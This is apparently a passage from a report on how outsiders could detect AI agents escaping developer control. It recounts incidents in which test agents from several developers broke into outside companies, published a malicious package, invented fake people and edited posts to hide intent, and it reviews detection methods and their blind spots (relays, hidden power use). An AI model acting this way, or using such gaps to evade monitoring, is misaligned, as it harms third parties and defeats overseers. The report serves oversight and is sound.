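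The matching credentials alone could have been a coincidence, because agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in public places where an unrelated attacker could also have found them. OpenAI therefore describes the match as making it "possible" that both companies were looking at the same incident. Hugging Face then supplied two more matches from its own evidence, where it had seen the same user account at Organization 1 and the hostname of OpenAI's package server (the name that identifies the machine on a network). Two unrelated attackers are unlikely to share a storage account, and the hostname pointed directly to OpenAI, so the three matches together made a common source hard to doubt.

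The companies had been in touch three days earlier, on 17 July, but neither had connected the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI asked only whether its data was safe. Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July had listed no hostnames, accounts or addresses from the attack. Victims often have good reasons to withhold such details during an investigation, but with them OpenAI could have searched its own logs and might have found the matches on 17 July, two days before the alert.

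In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the activity on its own network, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to recognise its part in the other attack. The account of how the link was made comes from the two companies themselves. METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour but not OpenAI's handling of the incident.

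The attack also affected outside companies other than Hugging Face. Agents directed it from a machine that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, and was running a different hacking test called CyberGym. Modal says that its platform was not compromised. By 28 July OpenAI had found that agents used four accounts on four other services during the incident. They used one as a relay and staging point and another to store data, and only read from the other two. They had also entered a few accounts during other tests. OpenAI found these cases in its own review and promised to notify the service owners. A service with millions of users is unlikely to notice the misuse of one account when the intruder logs in with the correct password, so some owners may have had no way to find out except through OpenAI's review.

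### If OpenAI had not looked, or had not spoken

OpenAI might easily have missed the link. The alert on 19 July came from a separate set of attacks, and the agents could have finished attacking Hugging Face without triggering it. Staff could also have responded as they did on 27 June, by noting that the activity came from a hacking test and letting it run. In either case, OpenAI would still have believed that it was only a customer of the victim. If a regulator had called on 18 July to ask whether any of OpenAI's models were involved, the company would probably have answered no in good faith, even though they were.

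OpenAI would have found it harder to stay silent after 20 July, because it had revealed that it had the stolen credentials when it asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and Hugging Face had the hostname. A company determined to hide its role would not have made that request. It could have deleted the agents' files and waited, knowing that Hugging Face was already replacing its passwords. Its role would then have stayed hidden only if OpenAI's responders and managers, its outside lawyers and CrowdStrike, the security company it hired to help investigate, all kept quiet.

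Without OpenAI's help, outsiders would still have had several leads:

- The target was unusual. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to hold material from ExploitGym and CyberGym. A thief looking for money would have had little use for them, but somebody taking the test would.
- The agents avoided doing damage. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that every destructive command sent to its cloud systems was a simulation, which changes nothing.
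- Modal's customer and Organization 1 held records of their own, which police could have requested.
- Some evidence was public. The agents had stored tools and stolen data in open repositories on Hugging Face, and the security firm HiddenLayer later used those repositories for its own analysis of the attack.
- OpenAI's hostname appeared in Hugging Face's evidence, although it is unclear when anyone there noticed it or recognised what it was.

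The first two leads would have narrowed the search to people running hacking tests on very capable models. That list would be short if it included only the leading developers, but ExploitGym is public, so an independent researcher or a criminal with a good model could also have run it. The outside machines would have helped less than they seem to, because the agents sent much of their traffic through relays. Investigators would have had to ask one company after another for records, and some might have expired before investigators could get them.

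The hostname is the only item on the list that named a company, and it would have shown only that one of OpenAI's servers was involved. An outside hacker could have broken into that server and used it to hide, as happens fairly often in ordinary attacks. To rule this out, investigators would have needed OpenAI's records of its tests, or an admission. Given time and legal powers, Hugging Face and the police could probably have traced the attack to OpenAI's network. They could not have shown from outside whether it was an accident or a crime, because the evidence that OpenAI's models were acting without a person's orders was in the company's files.

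A mistaken answer could have done harm too. Schneier asks readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, and thinks that the result would have been an international crisis. For five days after the disclosure, nothing in public ruled out such a company. An anonymous attack by capable AI agents, at a time of tension between governments, leaves plenty of room for officials to name the culprit they already expected. (Schneier also asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under US computer crime law, which is a separate matter from attribution.)

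### Whether this was loss of control

OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" that shows "the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", but avoids saying directly whether the attack was one.

Few people dispute that the agents went beyond what OpenAI permitted, and some of the agents recognized the problem in their written reasoning. One described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. Others refused to take part, and one called the activity on the message board "clearly unethical".

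The dispute over whether OpenAI lost control is about whether it could promptly stop or correct the agents. Some of the evidence suggests it could not. OpenAI tried to correct the problem on 5 July, but about two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents had found another way to the internet. They then operated beyond their permitted limits until 19 July, and nobody at OpenAI stopped them. When staff cleaned up the next day, they removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down every workload using the family of models mainly responsible, but they then found another version of it and shut that down on 29 July.

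One argument against calling the incident a loss of control is that nobody had ordered the agents to stop before 19 July. The repair on 5 July closed a hole in a server, and OpenAI chose to restart the tests. When staff decided to end the tests, they began doing so the same day, and OpenAI's account does not describe agents preventing a shutdown. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, regards the incident as a failure of security operations. Every agent could reach a shared server with internet access, and security engineers have known for decades to plan for a sandbox failing. Hatagale goes further and calls the behaviour "reward hacking, not misalignment", meaning that the models exploited a scoring system to get a good result. OpenAI also describes the behaviour as reward hacking, but treats reward hacking as a form of misalignment.

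Horatau's criticism of the sandbox is convincing, but it explains how OpenAI lost control more than it shows that OpenAI kept it. A harder objection is that OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any moment if it had known what they were doing. Between 8 and 19 July it did not know, so it could not use that ability to protect Hugging Face. If the ability to stop agents counted as control even when unused, a developer that failed to notice what its agents were doing would never count as having lost control, however much damage they did. On the definition used here, the incident was therefore a limited and recoverable loss of control. It would fall far short of the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*.

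The choice of label affects what investigators do next. If the cause was one badly designed server, they can repair it and close the case. If agents tend to exceed their limits when a task is hard enough, investigators also need to check what the same models did in other tests and whether other developers' models behave similarly. Anthropic made such a check after OpenAI's announcement, reviewing more than 141,000 sessions. It found intrusions of its own, and two of the affected organisations reportedly first heard about them from Anthropic, according to Securonix's *Episode II*.

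## Searching networks and public reports for traces of uncontrolled AI

Outsiders learned about OpenAI's agents in July 2026 because a victim noticed them. To find the next case sooner, an observer has to routinely search records that the developer doesn't control, such as public logs of website certificates and complaints that customers post online.

Bollinger and colleagues set out a plan for such a search in a study for the organisation Arcadia Impact, dated 23 June 2026. The plan relies on open-source intelligence (OSINT), the systematic collection and analysis of publicly available information. Over twelve weeks, the researchers reviewed the literature in four fields and interviewed 14 practitioners. The interviewees, who spoke anonymously, included security engineers, people who deploy frontier models (the most advanced ones) and specialists in nuclear non-proliferation.

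### Two scenarios and twelve traces

The study uses two scenarios. In the first, an agent escapes its developer and gathers computing power, money and other resources. In the study's example, the agent asks for extra computing power through ordinary-looking requests, copies itself to outside machines with stolen credentials and earns cryptocurrency by reporting software bugs for rewards. In the second, an organisation gives an agent wide access to its systems and the agent gradually exceeds what anyone intended. For example, a defence ministry's supply system might reroute equipment for efficiency, explain each decision plausibly and leave front-line units short when fighting starts.

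The escaping agent is easier to detect from outside because it has to get its resources from someone else. Bollinger and colleagues still suggest putting more early effort into the institutional scenario, since existing models could already cause it. An AI developer could experience both scenarios, one after the other. Its agents have permission to use its code and chips, so an outsider sees nothing until they try to use something that belongs to someone else. Neither scenario quite fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they broke out to find the answers to a test.

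The authors list 12 traces and rate each for feasibility, meaning how practical it is to look for, and for its value in detecting a loss of control:

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Users' transcripts of an AI disobeying, manipulating or pursuing its own aims | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | High | High |
| Traffic to the companies that run frontier models | Medium | High |
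| Plausible explanations that hide how much a system is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other machines | Low (high with a regulator's access) | High |
| Purchasing records, budgets and regulatory filings | High | Medium |
| Public code repositories and leaked keys | High | Medium |
| AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Security checks on software suppliers | Medium | Medium |
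| Habits in how agents set up servers, such as preferred domain names | Medium | Medium |
| Chains of decisions that a person would be unlikely to make | Medium | Medium |
| Activity at a pace no person could keep up | Medium | Low |

These ratings rest on few opinions. Four interviews informed the chapter on technical traces, and three informed the chapter on agents' behaviour.

### Domain and certificate records

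An agent that sets up its own server may leave entries in two kinds of record. One is passive DNS, the histories that security companies keep of which domain names have pointed to which network addresses. The other is public logs of certificates, the digital documents that let a website offer encrypted connections. The main browsers generally accept a certificate only if its issuer has entered it in such a log, and anyone can search the logs by domain name.

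An observer would start with domain names known to belong to a developer or its contractors, list the certificates issued for them and watch for new machine names. The observer would then find each new machine's address and hosting company, and check passive DNS for other names at the same address. Ten new servers at a hosting company the developer has never used would be worth asking the developer about. A product launch could look similar, so the observer needs months of earlier records to know what is normal.

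Bollinger and colleagues rate the feasibility of this kind of search as low because the most useful network data is private. Agents may also not need new domain names. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked partly through accounts on existing services, which would not have looked unusual in certificate logs. An observer who does find a suspicious new server learns only that it exists, not what software it runs.

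One interviewee suggested looking for habits that recur across servers, such as a preference for certain cloud providers or stray emojis in automated status messages. A library of such habits could help link machines that the same kind of agent had set up. The authors concede that a single anecdote about emojis doesn't yet justify much of an analyst's time.

### Traffic to the providers of frontier models

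A frontier model needs at least eight to sixteen specialised chips to run, according to one interviewee, and some designs need more than seventy. An agent on an ordinary computer therefore usually sends each step of its reasoning to one of a few large providers. Encryption hides the content, but the local network's operator can see the destination, the time and the amount of data.

Monitoring this traffic works best on machines that have no reason to contact an AI company. Suppose a hospital's network staff find that the server for booking scans, which had never contacted a model provider before, made 40,000 connections to one over a weekend. They would have good reason to take the server offline and investigate, whereas the same weekend traffic might be normal at a software company.

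Bollinger and colleagues count this among the methods that need no privileged access, which is hard to accept. The hospital can see its own connections, and a provider can see who is calling its models, but a journalist or a foreign government normally sees neither. The method also misses models on a developer's own machines, and an agent could avoid the big providers by renting a server and running a model that anyone can download. One interviewee dismissed local models as "really not that smart", but was talking about consumer hardware costing under $5,000, and a rented server can run much larger ones. (The rental might show up in cloud bills or measurements of chip use.)

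### Public code and over-thorough work

Programmers publish and discuss code on sites such as GitHub, where each change carries an account name and a time. An observer can search there for accounts with no history, leaked passwords, or work that continues for days without a break. The study mentions a 56-hour burst of changes but gives unusual pace little weight, because an agent could easily imitate office hours. One interviewee said that people increasingly keep AI-modified code to themselves because they don't trust it enough to put their names on it.

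A month after the study appeared, agents left a much clearer trail on GitHub. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' hacking ability with internet access deliberately switched on. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how, between 25 and 28 July, an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press for its approval. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

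A maintainer of the project refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. Both judged the code correctly, but nothing in the report suggests that either knew it came from a government test. AISI found out separately, when its security staff saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. It stopped the tests within an hour of that alert, about three days after the behaviour began.

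The interviewees thought excessive thoroughness was the best way to tell an autonomous agent from a person. Human intruders have limited time, so they do the minimum. A person disguising stolen code might rename a few variables, while an agent might scramble the entire program. A related sign is a mismatch between skill and purpose, such as an attack worthy of a national intelligence agency on a target of no importance. To use either sign, an observer has to compare what was done with what the apparent task required.

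The attack on Hugging Face fits this description well, with thousands of actions in pursuit of a few test solutions. Anthropic's incidents, discussed below, fit less well because its models used basic techniques that ordinary criminals often use, such as guessing weak passwords. In one case Mythos 5 went to disproportionate lengths to open an account, trying to find money for a phone number so that it could register an email address. All of that effort was visible only in the full transcript, which Anthropic held. The victims saw a stolen password or a strange database query. Bollinger and colleagues' "high" rating for feasibility is therefore too generous for most outsiders.

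The paper describes its methods as exploratory and says that nobody has validated them on real incidents, because none had been confirmed. It also quotes a security engineer on years of attempts to flag unusual behaviour automatically: "we never really succeeded at that." Descriptions of known attacks, written by people, had worked better, but writing them requires examples, and in June 2026 the public had hardly any. By then, at least two of Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations, one of them in January, but nobody had noticed. Anthropic has since published one transcript, so researchers can now check whether any of the 12 traces would have revealed a real case.

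### What customers report

The Loss of Control Observatory searches for misbehaviour in AI systems that people use every day. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from AISI. According to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026), it relies on screenshots of conversations and logs of agents' commands that users post on X. The staff look for cases where the system deceived its user, ignored instructions or got round a safeguard. In one case, an agent published a hostile article about a software developer who had rejected its code.

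The Observatory's researchers collected more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026 for its first report. They judged 698 of them, about one in 260, to be credible incidents related to scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while avoiding human oversight. The transcripts need screening because a post may be a joke, or may leave out the instruction that told the agent to do what it did. Bollinger and colleagues value the transcripts as evidence of behaviour in normal use, but want checks as strict as those in other fields where people circulate fakes. They rate this source highly, but their rating is not fully independent because their expert adviser, Tommy Shaffer Shane, co-wrote the Observatory's report.

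The monthly count in March was 4.9 times the count in October. The latest monthly figure in the press is for July 2026, when the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents, almost double the number in June. *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, from the less established website 0dev, gives 306 for July, an increase of 93.67%, which implies 158 in June. It puts the total by August at 1,664. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 1,600 for 2026 alone, which is probably a misreading of the same running total.

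June may have been unusually quiet. If the total includes the 698 early incidents, subtracting those and the counts for June and July leaves about 500 for April, May and whatever part of August had been counted. Unless August accounted for a large share of those 500, April and May were both busier than June, and the comparison with June makes the growth look steeper than it was.

### Whether a rise means worse behaviour

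The Observatory's count depends on four things:

incidents counted = tasks given to AI × share that go wrong × share of those that users notice and post × share of posts that the Observatory finds and accepts

As a hypothetical example, if people gave AI systems 40% more tasks in July and were 40% more likely to post about a failure, the count would rise by 96%, slightly more than the rise 0dev reports, with no change in the models' behaviour. There is good reason to suspect that publicity made people more likely to post. The attack on Hugging Face became public on 16 July, and Anthropic announced its own cases on 30 July, so a user whose coding agent deleted a folder that month may have just read several stories about out-of-control agents.

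Some of this can be tested with data that the Observatory or an outside researcher could gather:

- Daily counts would show whether the rise began before 16 July. If it did, the news about Hugging Face cannot have started it.
- Each post can be sorted by when the event happened as well as when the user posted it, because publicity prompts people to bring up old stories.
- Posts about dull faults in the same products, such as crashes, make a useful comparison. If they doubled too, usage or general chatter probably explains the increase.
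- Researchers can give old and new models the same tasks repeatedly, which removes the effect of both usage and publicity.

Anthropic ran a version of the last test, using a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The company is cautious about applying these results to the real world, but they show how the rate of bad behaviour can fall from one model to the next while the number of reports keeps rising, if enough people start using the newer model.

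The July doubling is thus weak evidence that models had become worse. The fivefold rise over the first six months is harder to attribute to increased usage or posting, because the increase would have had to be enormous, though both were growing. The counts are better evidence that the behaviour exists in many products, and they give developers and regulators real examples to investigate.

Customers' reports are even weaker evidence of what is happening inside a developer. Customers don't use the unreleased models, and the versions they do use have safeguards that developers often remove for internal tests. Customers could not have complained on X about the intrusions by Anthropic's models, because no customer was involved. But the reports can reveal a model's tendencies. Anthropic says that its models had already shown milder forms of the recklessness behind the intrusions. If users of a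 released model keep complaining that it ignores limits to finish a task, an outsider can reasonably ask the developer how it contains the next model in the same family.

### What incident databases add

Several organisations keep public lists of AI failures, mostly drawn from news reports. These lists are useful for looking up past cases but slow to warn of new ones. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one that uses AI to summarise press coverage. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) is dated 6 August, the day after Meta's disclosure. The AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone, based its entry about the AISI tests on AISI's own report and articles about it.

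Counting entries in these databases can mislead. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry about the Observatory's 300 incidents in July. Incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached almost 1,700 by September 2026, but the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* features a police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. An observer of AI developers has to filter out many incidents like this one. A tracker at MIT uses a language model to sort the database's incidents and score the severity of 13 categories of harm, which makes filtering easier but adds another step that can go wrong.

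When someone runs AI agents on private hardware, a complaint from a person who dealt with the agents may be the only outside record of them. Bollinger and colleagues point out that nobody in government or industry has taken on the job of investigating such complaints.

A developer's own records can contain many more events than outsiders have counted. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over 80 loss-of-control incidents. METR had documented 44 by that summer. The two counts may be based on different definitions of an incident, and the state still has to prove its case.

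### Intrusions that nobody noticed for months

Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI used the same outside firm, Irregular, to test their models' hacking ability. In a typical exercise, the firm hides secret information on a simulated network and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Some of these networks were connected to the internet by mistake, and models that had been told they were offline attacked real organisations.

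The table shows who found each case, with AISI's included for comparison. It is based on accounts that Anthropic and AISI published and, for Meta, on press reports.

| Incident | When it happened | Evidence outside the tester | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | January 2026 | The victims' systems | Anthropic, in August |
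| Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target | Between April and July | The company's servers, and a database with several hundred rows of real data | Anthropic, by 24 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package | Between April and July | The package, public for about an hour; 15 systems ran it | PyPI's automatic checks removed the package; Anthropic found the source by 24 July |
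| An unreleased Anthropic research model broke into a company | Between April and July | The company's web application; scans of about 9,000 targets | Anthropic, by 24 July |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into a company | No date given | Changes to the company's internal systems | Unclear; public on 5 August |
| Agents in AISI's test targeted an open-source project | 25–28 July | Code, comments and false accounts on GitHub | The project's maintainer refused the code; AISI found the source on 28 July |

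Anthropic started looking on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement two days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company stopped all its hacking tests that day, identified three incidents by the next day and contacted the victims on 27 July. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything, although the earliest incident dated from April.

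The malicious package came closest to exposing a model from outside. Mythos 5 uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install software, under a name that appeared in a fictional company's installation instructions for its staff. One of the real systems that ran it was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials from the scanner to get into that company's database. PyPI's security systems detected the package and removed it as they would any other malware, but PyPI had no reason to connect it with an AI developer. If developers gave registries a list of the network addresses their tests use, registries could check uploads for a match, though this would miss an agent working through a relay.

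The other traces were even harder to notice. An owner of one of the 9,000 scanned targets would have seen a brief probe like those that reach most internet-facing machines every day. An analyst comparing records from hundreds of owners might have spotted a common source, but would still have had to work out whose it was.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why the company hadn't found the problem in its own logs. Real attacks were hard to tell from the hacking that the tests called for, as at OpenAI in June. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's first review found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, someone reading a few hundred transcripts at random would almost certainly find nothing. A search for connections to public internet addresses is much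 more likely to find an incident.

Even Anthropic's review initially missed the January incident. Anthropic had used AI agents to search for transcripts of tests that might have had internet access, and the agents overlooked a set that did, including the transcript of that incident. It came to light in August only because staff were assembling transcripts for an independent review that METR was preparing. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

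Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, and that this was closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had dismissed strong evidence that they were not in a simulation, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs. Its first account was prompt and probably sincere, but an outsider who stopped investigating in July would have missed one incident and recorded the wrong cause.

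Meta's case became public by another route, a news report citing people familiar with the matter. Mann published *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* in The Information on 5 August, and Meta confirmed the case later that day. In the statement quoted by CTV News, the company blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said it was investigating, but didn't say when the break-in happened or who had noticed it. Two days later, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) raised questions in a letter about Meta's ability to detect unusual behaviour as it happens.

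Irregular's post gives neither a total nor any dates. Irregular argues that the public disclosures all concern the same underlying issue and are "not materially separate incidents". In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that a shared cause doesn't make several break-ins into one, and that an outside reader can't check anything in the post. He is right that the break-ins should be counted separately, because each victim has its own stolen data to deal with.

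The shared cause did give outsiders a lead. Anthropic named Irregular on 30 July, six days before the news about Meta, and Irregular says publicly that it works with the leading AI developers. In those six days, a regulator or reporter could have asked each developer whether its models had been through the same tests.

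## Measuring computing power and electricity from outside

Running a capable AI model takes specialised chips (accelerators), which use a great deal of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat. Outsiders can measure some of this without the developer's consent. But most of these measurements cover a whole building or company, and a rogue deployment may occupy only a tiny part of it.

### Photographs of cooling equipment

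The research group Epoch AI estimates the power of large data centres mainly from pictures taken overhead. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts find sites through news, company announcements, permits and satellite images. Three visible features distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The analysts count the cooling units, measure their fans and estimate how much heat such equipment can remove. From this they calculate the site's IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment itself:

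IT power = cooling capacity of one unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit.

Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its cooling estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because the group had used the same comparisons to adjust its model. A better guide is its more general estimate that 80% of its IT power figures should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another causes larger errors. The analysts first mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building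 of that size.

Counting cooling fans requires images at about 30 centimetres per pixel. The free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten metres per pixel, show only cleared land and new buildings. Sharp images are also infrequent. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a record of SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, includes five high-resolution images from a construction period of about 16 months, or roughly one every three months.

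For that reason, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images more for following construction than for watching a finished site. They are particularly good for checking company announcements. In April 2025, the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, said that its steel structures were complete, but images from August showed them only nearing completion. Images of Colossus 2 also fell short of what had been claimed, showing only 350 megawatts of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

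Cooling equipment indicates how much power a site could use, and thermal images can show whether it is using any. SynMax's *From land clearing to thermal signatures* describes a drone flight over a 50-megawatt unit that had reportedly started up in October 2025. The cooling equipment on the roof was uniformly cold, so the company concluded that the unit was not yet running. SatVu (2025) produced a thermal image of a Texas bitcoin-mining site from orbit, at a resolution of 3.5 metres per pixel. Both companies sell this kind of monitoring and have an interest in presenting it well. Even a perfect thermal image records only a single moment and can't show whether anyone authorised the computing, because chips give off the same heat either way.

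### Sites that nobody has declared

Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The database often misses sites below 100 megawatts. Even for well-documented sites, it may not show which company is using the chips, because rental agreements are often secret.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that the smallest data centre outsiders can find is about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators. A site of that size normally needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, yet the computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to roughly nine times that size have a cooling tower, so the combination looks unusual from above. At one megawatt, the cooling equipment resembles that of hospitals and supermarkets,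 and at a tenth of a megawatt, the installation fits inside a 12-metre container.

The 10-megawatt limit comes largely from one test of a program that searches satellite images. The program found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed the only four below. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the limit assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that concealment could work even for 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) argues that an ordinary industrial building is a much easier hiding place than the sea floor.

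Researchers can use sales records to estimate who owns AI chips without finding the buildings that house them. A handful of companies make nearly all the advanced chips and the memory they need, so researchers can estimate production and then trace the buyers. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. The records are slow, since Epoch AI assumes a gap of about three months between a chip's sale and its use. They also show who owns the chips but not how they are used.

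Chip records help detect a company that is secretly building a cluster, but they would not show whether agents had taken over chips their developer bought openly.

### What an electricity meter can show

Electricity companies can monitor a data centre more continuously than anyone else outside it, and they are starting to ask what happens inside. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, issued an alert called *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). The alert asks grid companies to find out each computing site's highest and lowest expected demand, how fast that demand can change, and how much of the site is for training, serving customers or mining cryptocurrency. It also asks for continuous electrical recordings. NERC wants the data to prevent blackouts and can't penalise companies that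 ignore the alert. It also plans to individually register computing sites of 20 megawatts or more.

Knowing whether a site is training a model or only running finished ones would help an observer test a developer's claims. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried to tell the difference from a single meter on a site's main supply. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and pause about once a second to exchange results. Power drops by around 30% at each pause, which gives the site's electricity use a regular rhythm. Running models for customers, known as inference, has no shared rhythm because requests arrive at random.

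The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research:

1. They split each five-minute recording into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
2. In each piece, they measured how strongly every frequency in a band around one cycle per second stood out from the rest.
3. A program found the path through the pieces that stayed on the strongest frequencies while changing as little as possible from one piece to the next.
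4. If the path's score was higher than 99% of the scores from simulated sites without a large training run, they counted it as training.

The method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator was not trying to hide them and the meter took at least two readings a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Ordinary billing data, with a reading every few minutes or every hour, would not show the rhythm at all. However, *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026), from the US laboratory PNNL, found that sensors already on the grid record slow oscillations well but fast ones poorly.

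At a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute period, an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the results over a whole day, which cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% per day. The combined test caught 87% of runs even against the most effective disguise they tried, which nearly doubled the computing work needed to train a small model.

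All the meter readings in this study were simulated. The training part of the simulation follows published measurements, but the team built the inference part itself and had no real site to check it against. Some innocent work would also trigger the detector, such as processing large batches of documents in a regular cycle. The best results from real hardware come from measurements taken much closer to the chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) separated training from other work with 97% accuracy, but its probe has to be inside the data centre.

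Large changes in demand often have ordinary explanations. Henry's *Large Load Risk* describes how data centres in Northern Virginia dropped about 3,000 megawatts of demand on 22 July 2026 because a fault on a transmission line had made them switch to backup power. OpenAI had announced the day before that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and an observer with only the demand figures might have suspected an emergency shutdown of AI systems.

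### A thousand accelerators at Colossus 2

Colossus 2, with an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power, was the second-largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. A rogue deployment there using 1,000 accelerators at 1.5 kilowatts each would need 1.5 megawatts, or 0.16% of the site's capacity. The real chips may use about 1.9 kilowatts each, based on a company filing cited by Epoch AI that gives 210 megawatts for 110,000 of them. That would raise the share to 0.2%.

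A satellite could not reveal the rogue deployment. If the estimate of 946 megawatts is off by a factor of 1.4, the true figure could be anywhere from 676 to 1,324 megawatts. In September 2025 the site had 121 chillers with a combined capacity of 200 megawatts, or about 1.65 megawatts each. The rogue deployment would produce less heat than one chiller can remove, and its chips were already in the building, so nobody would need to install another chiller.

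Electricity readings are more precise, but demand at such a site changes constantly. If the whole site were running one training job, each pause would cut demand by about 280 megawatts, almost 190 times what the rogue deployment uses. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes demand falling within seconds from nearly full power to an idle level of 20–25%. At Colossus 2, that would be a drop of around 700 megawatts. At sites that serve customers, demand also varies with the time of day and the day of the week.

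An observer can remove some of this variation by averaging the readings and comparing like with like, for example one Tuesday afternoon with another. The remaining variation determines how large a deployment has to be before it shows. A common rule is to investigate a rise of more than three standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how far readings typically stray from their average:

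smallest visible deployment = 3 × standard deviation of normal demand

Operators rarely publish detailed demand data, so the percentages in this table are assumptions.

| Standard deviation, as a share of 946 MW | In megawatts | Smallest visible deployment | Accelerators at 1.5 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.7 | 14 MW | 9,500 |
| 1% | 9.5 | 28 MW | 19,000 |
| 5% | 47 | 142 MW | 95,000 |
| 10% | 95 | 284 MW | 189,000 |

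A deployment on 1,000 accelerators would show in a site's electricity demand only if normal demand varied by no more than about 0.05%. If daily averages had a standard deviation of 2% and each day were independent of the last, detecting the deployment would take almost eight years of readings before it began and another eight years after. A site can change greatly in far less time. Colossus 2, for example, grew from 239 to 946 megawatts in eight months.

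The calculation also assumes that the deployment adds to the site's demand, but it may add very little. Idle chips already draw 20–25% of full power, so putting 1,000 of them to work adds only about 1.2 megawatts. If the agents take chips away from authorised work, the total hardly changes. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (Majumder, Yu and Xie, 2026) reports simulations in which queued jobs fill the gaps when customers' demand falls. A rogue job in the same gap would look like any other queued job. In the invented case of agents running on a cancelled project's chips, the reading would be the same as if the project had continued, even on a more accurate meter.

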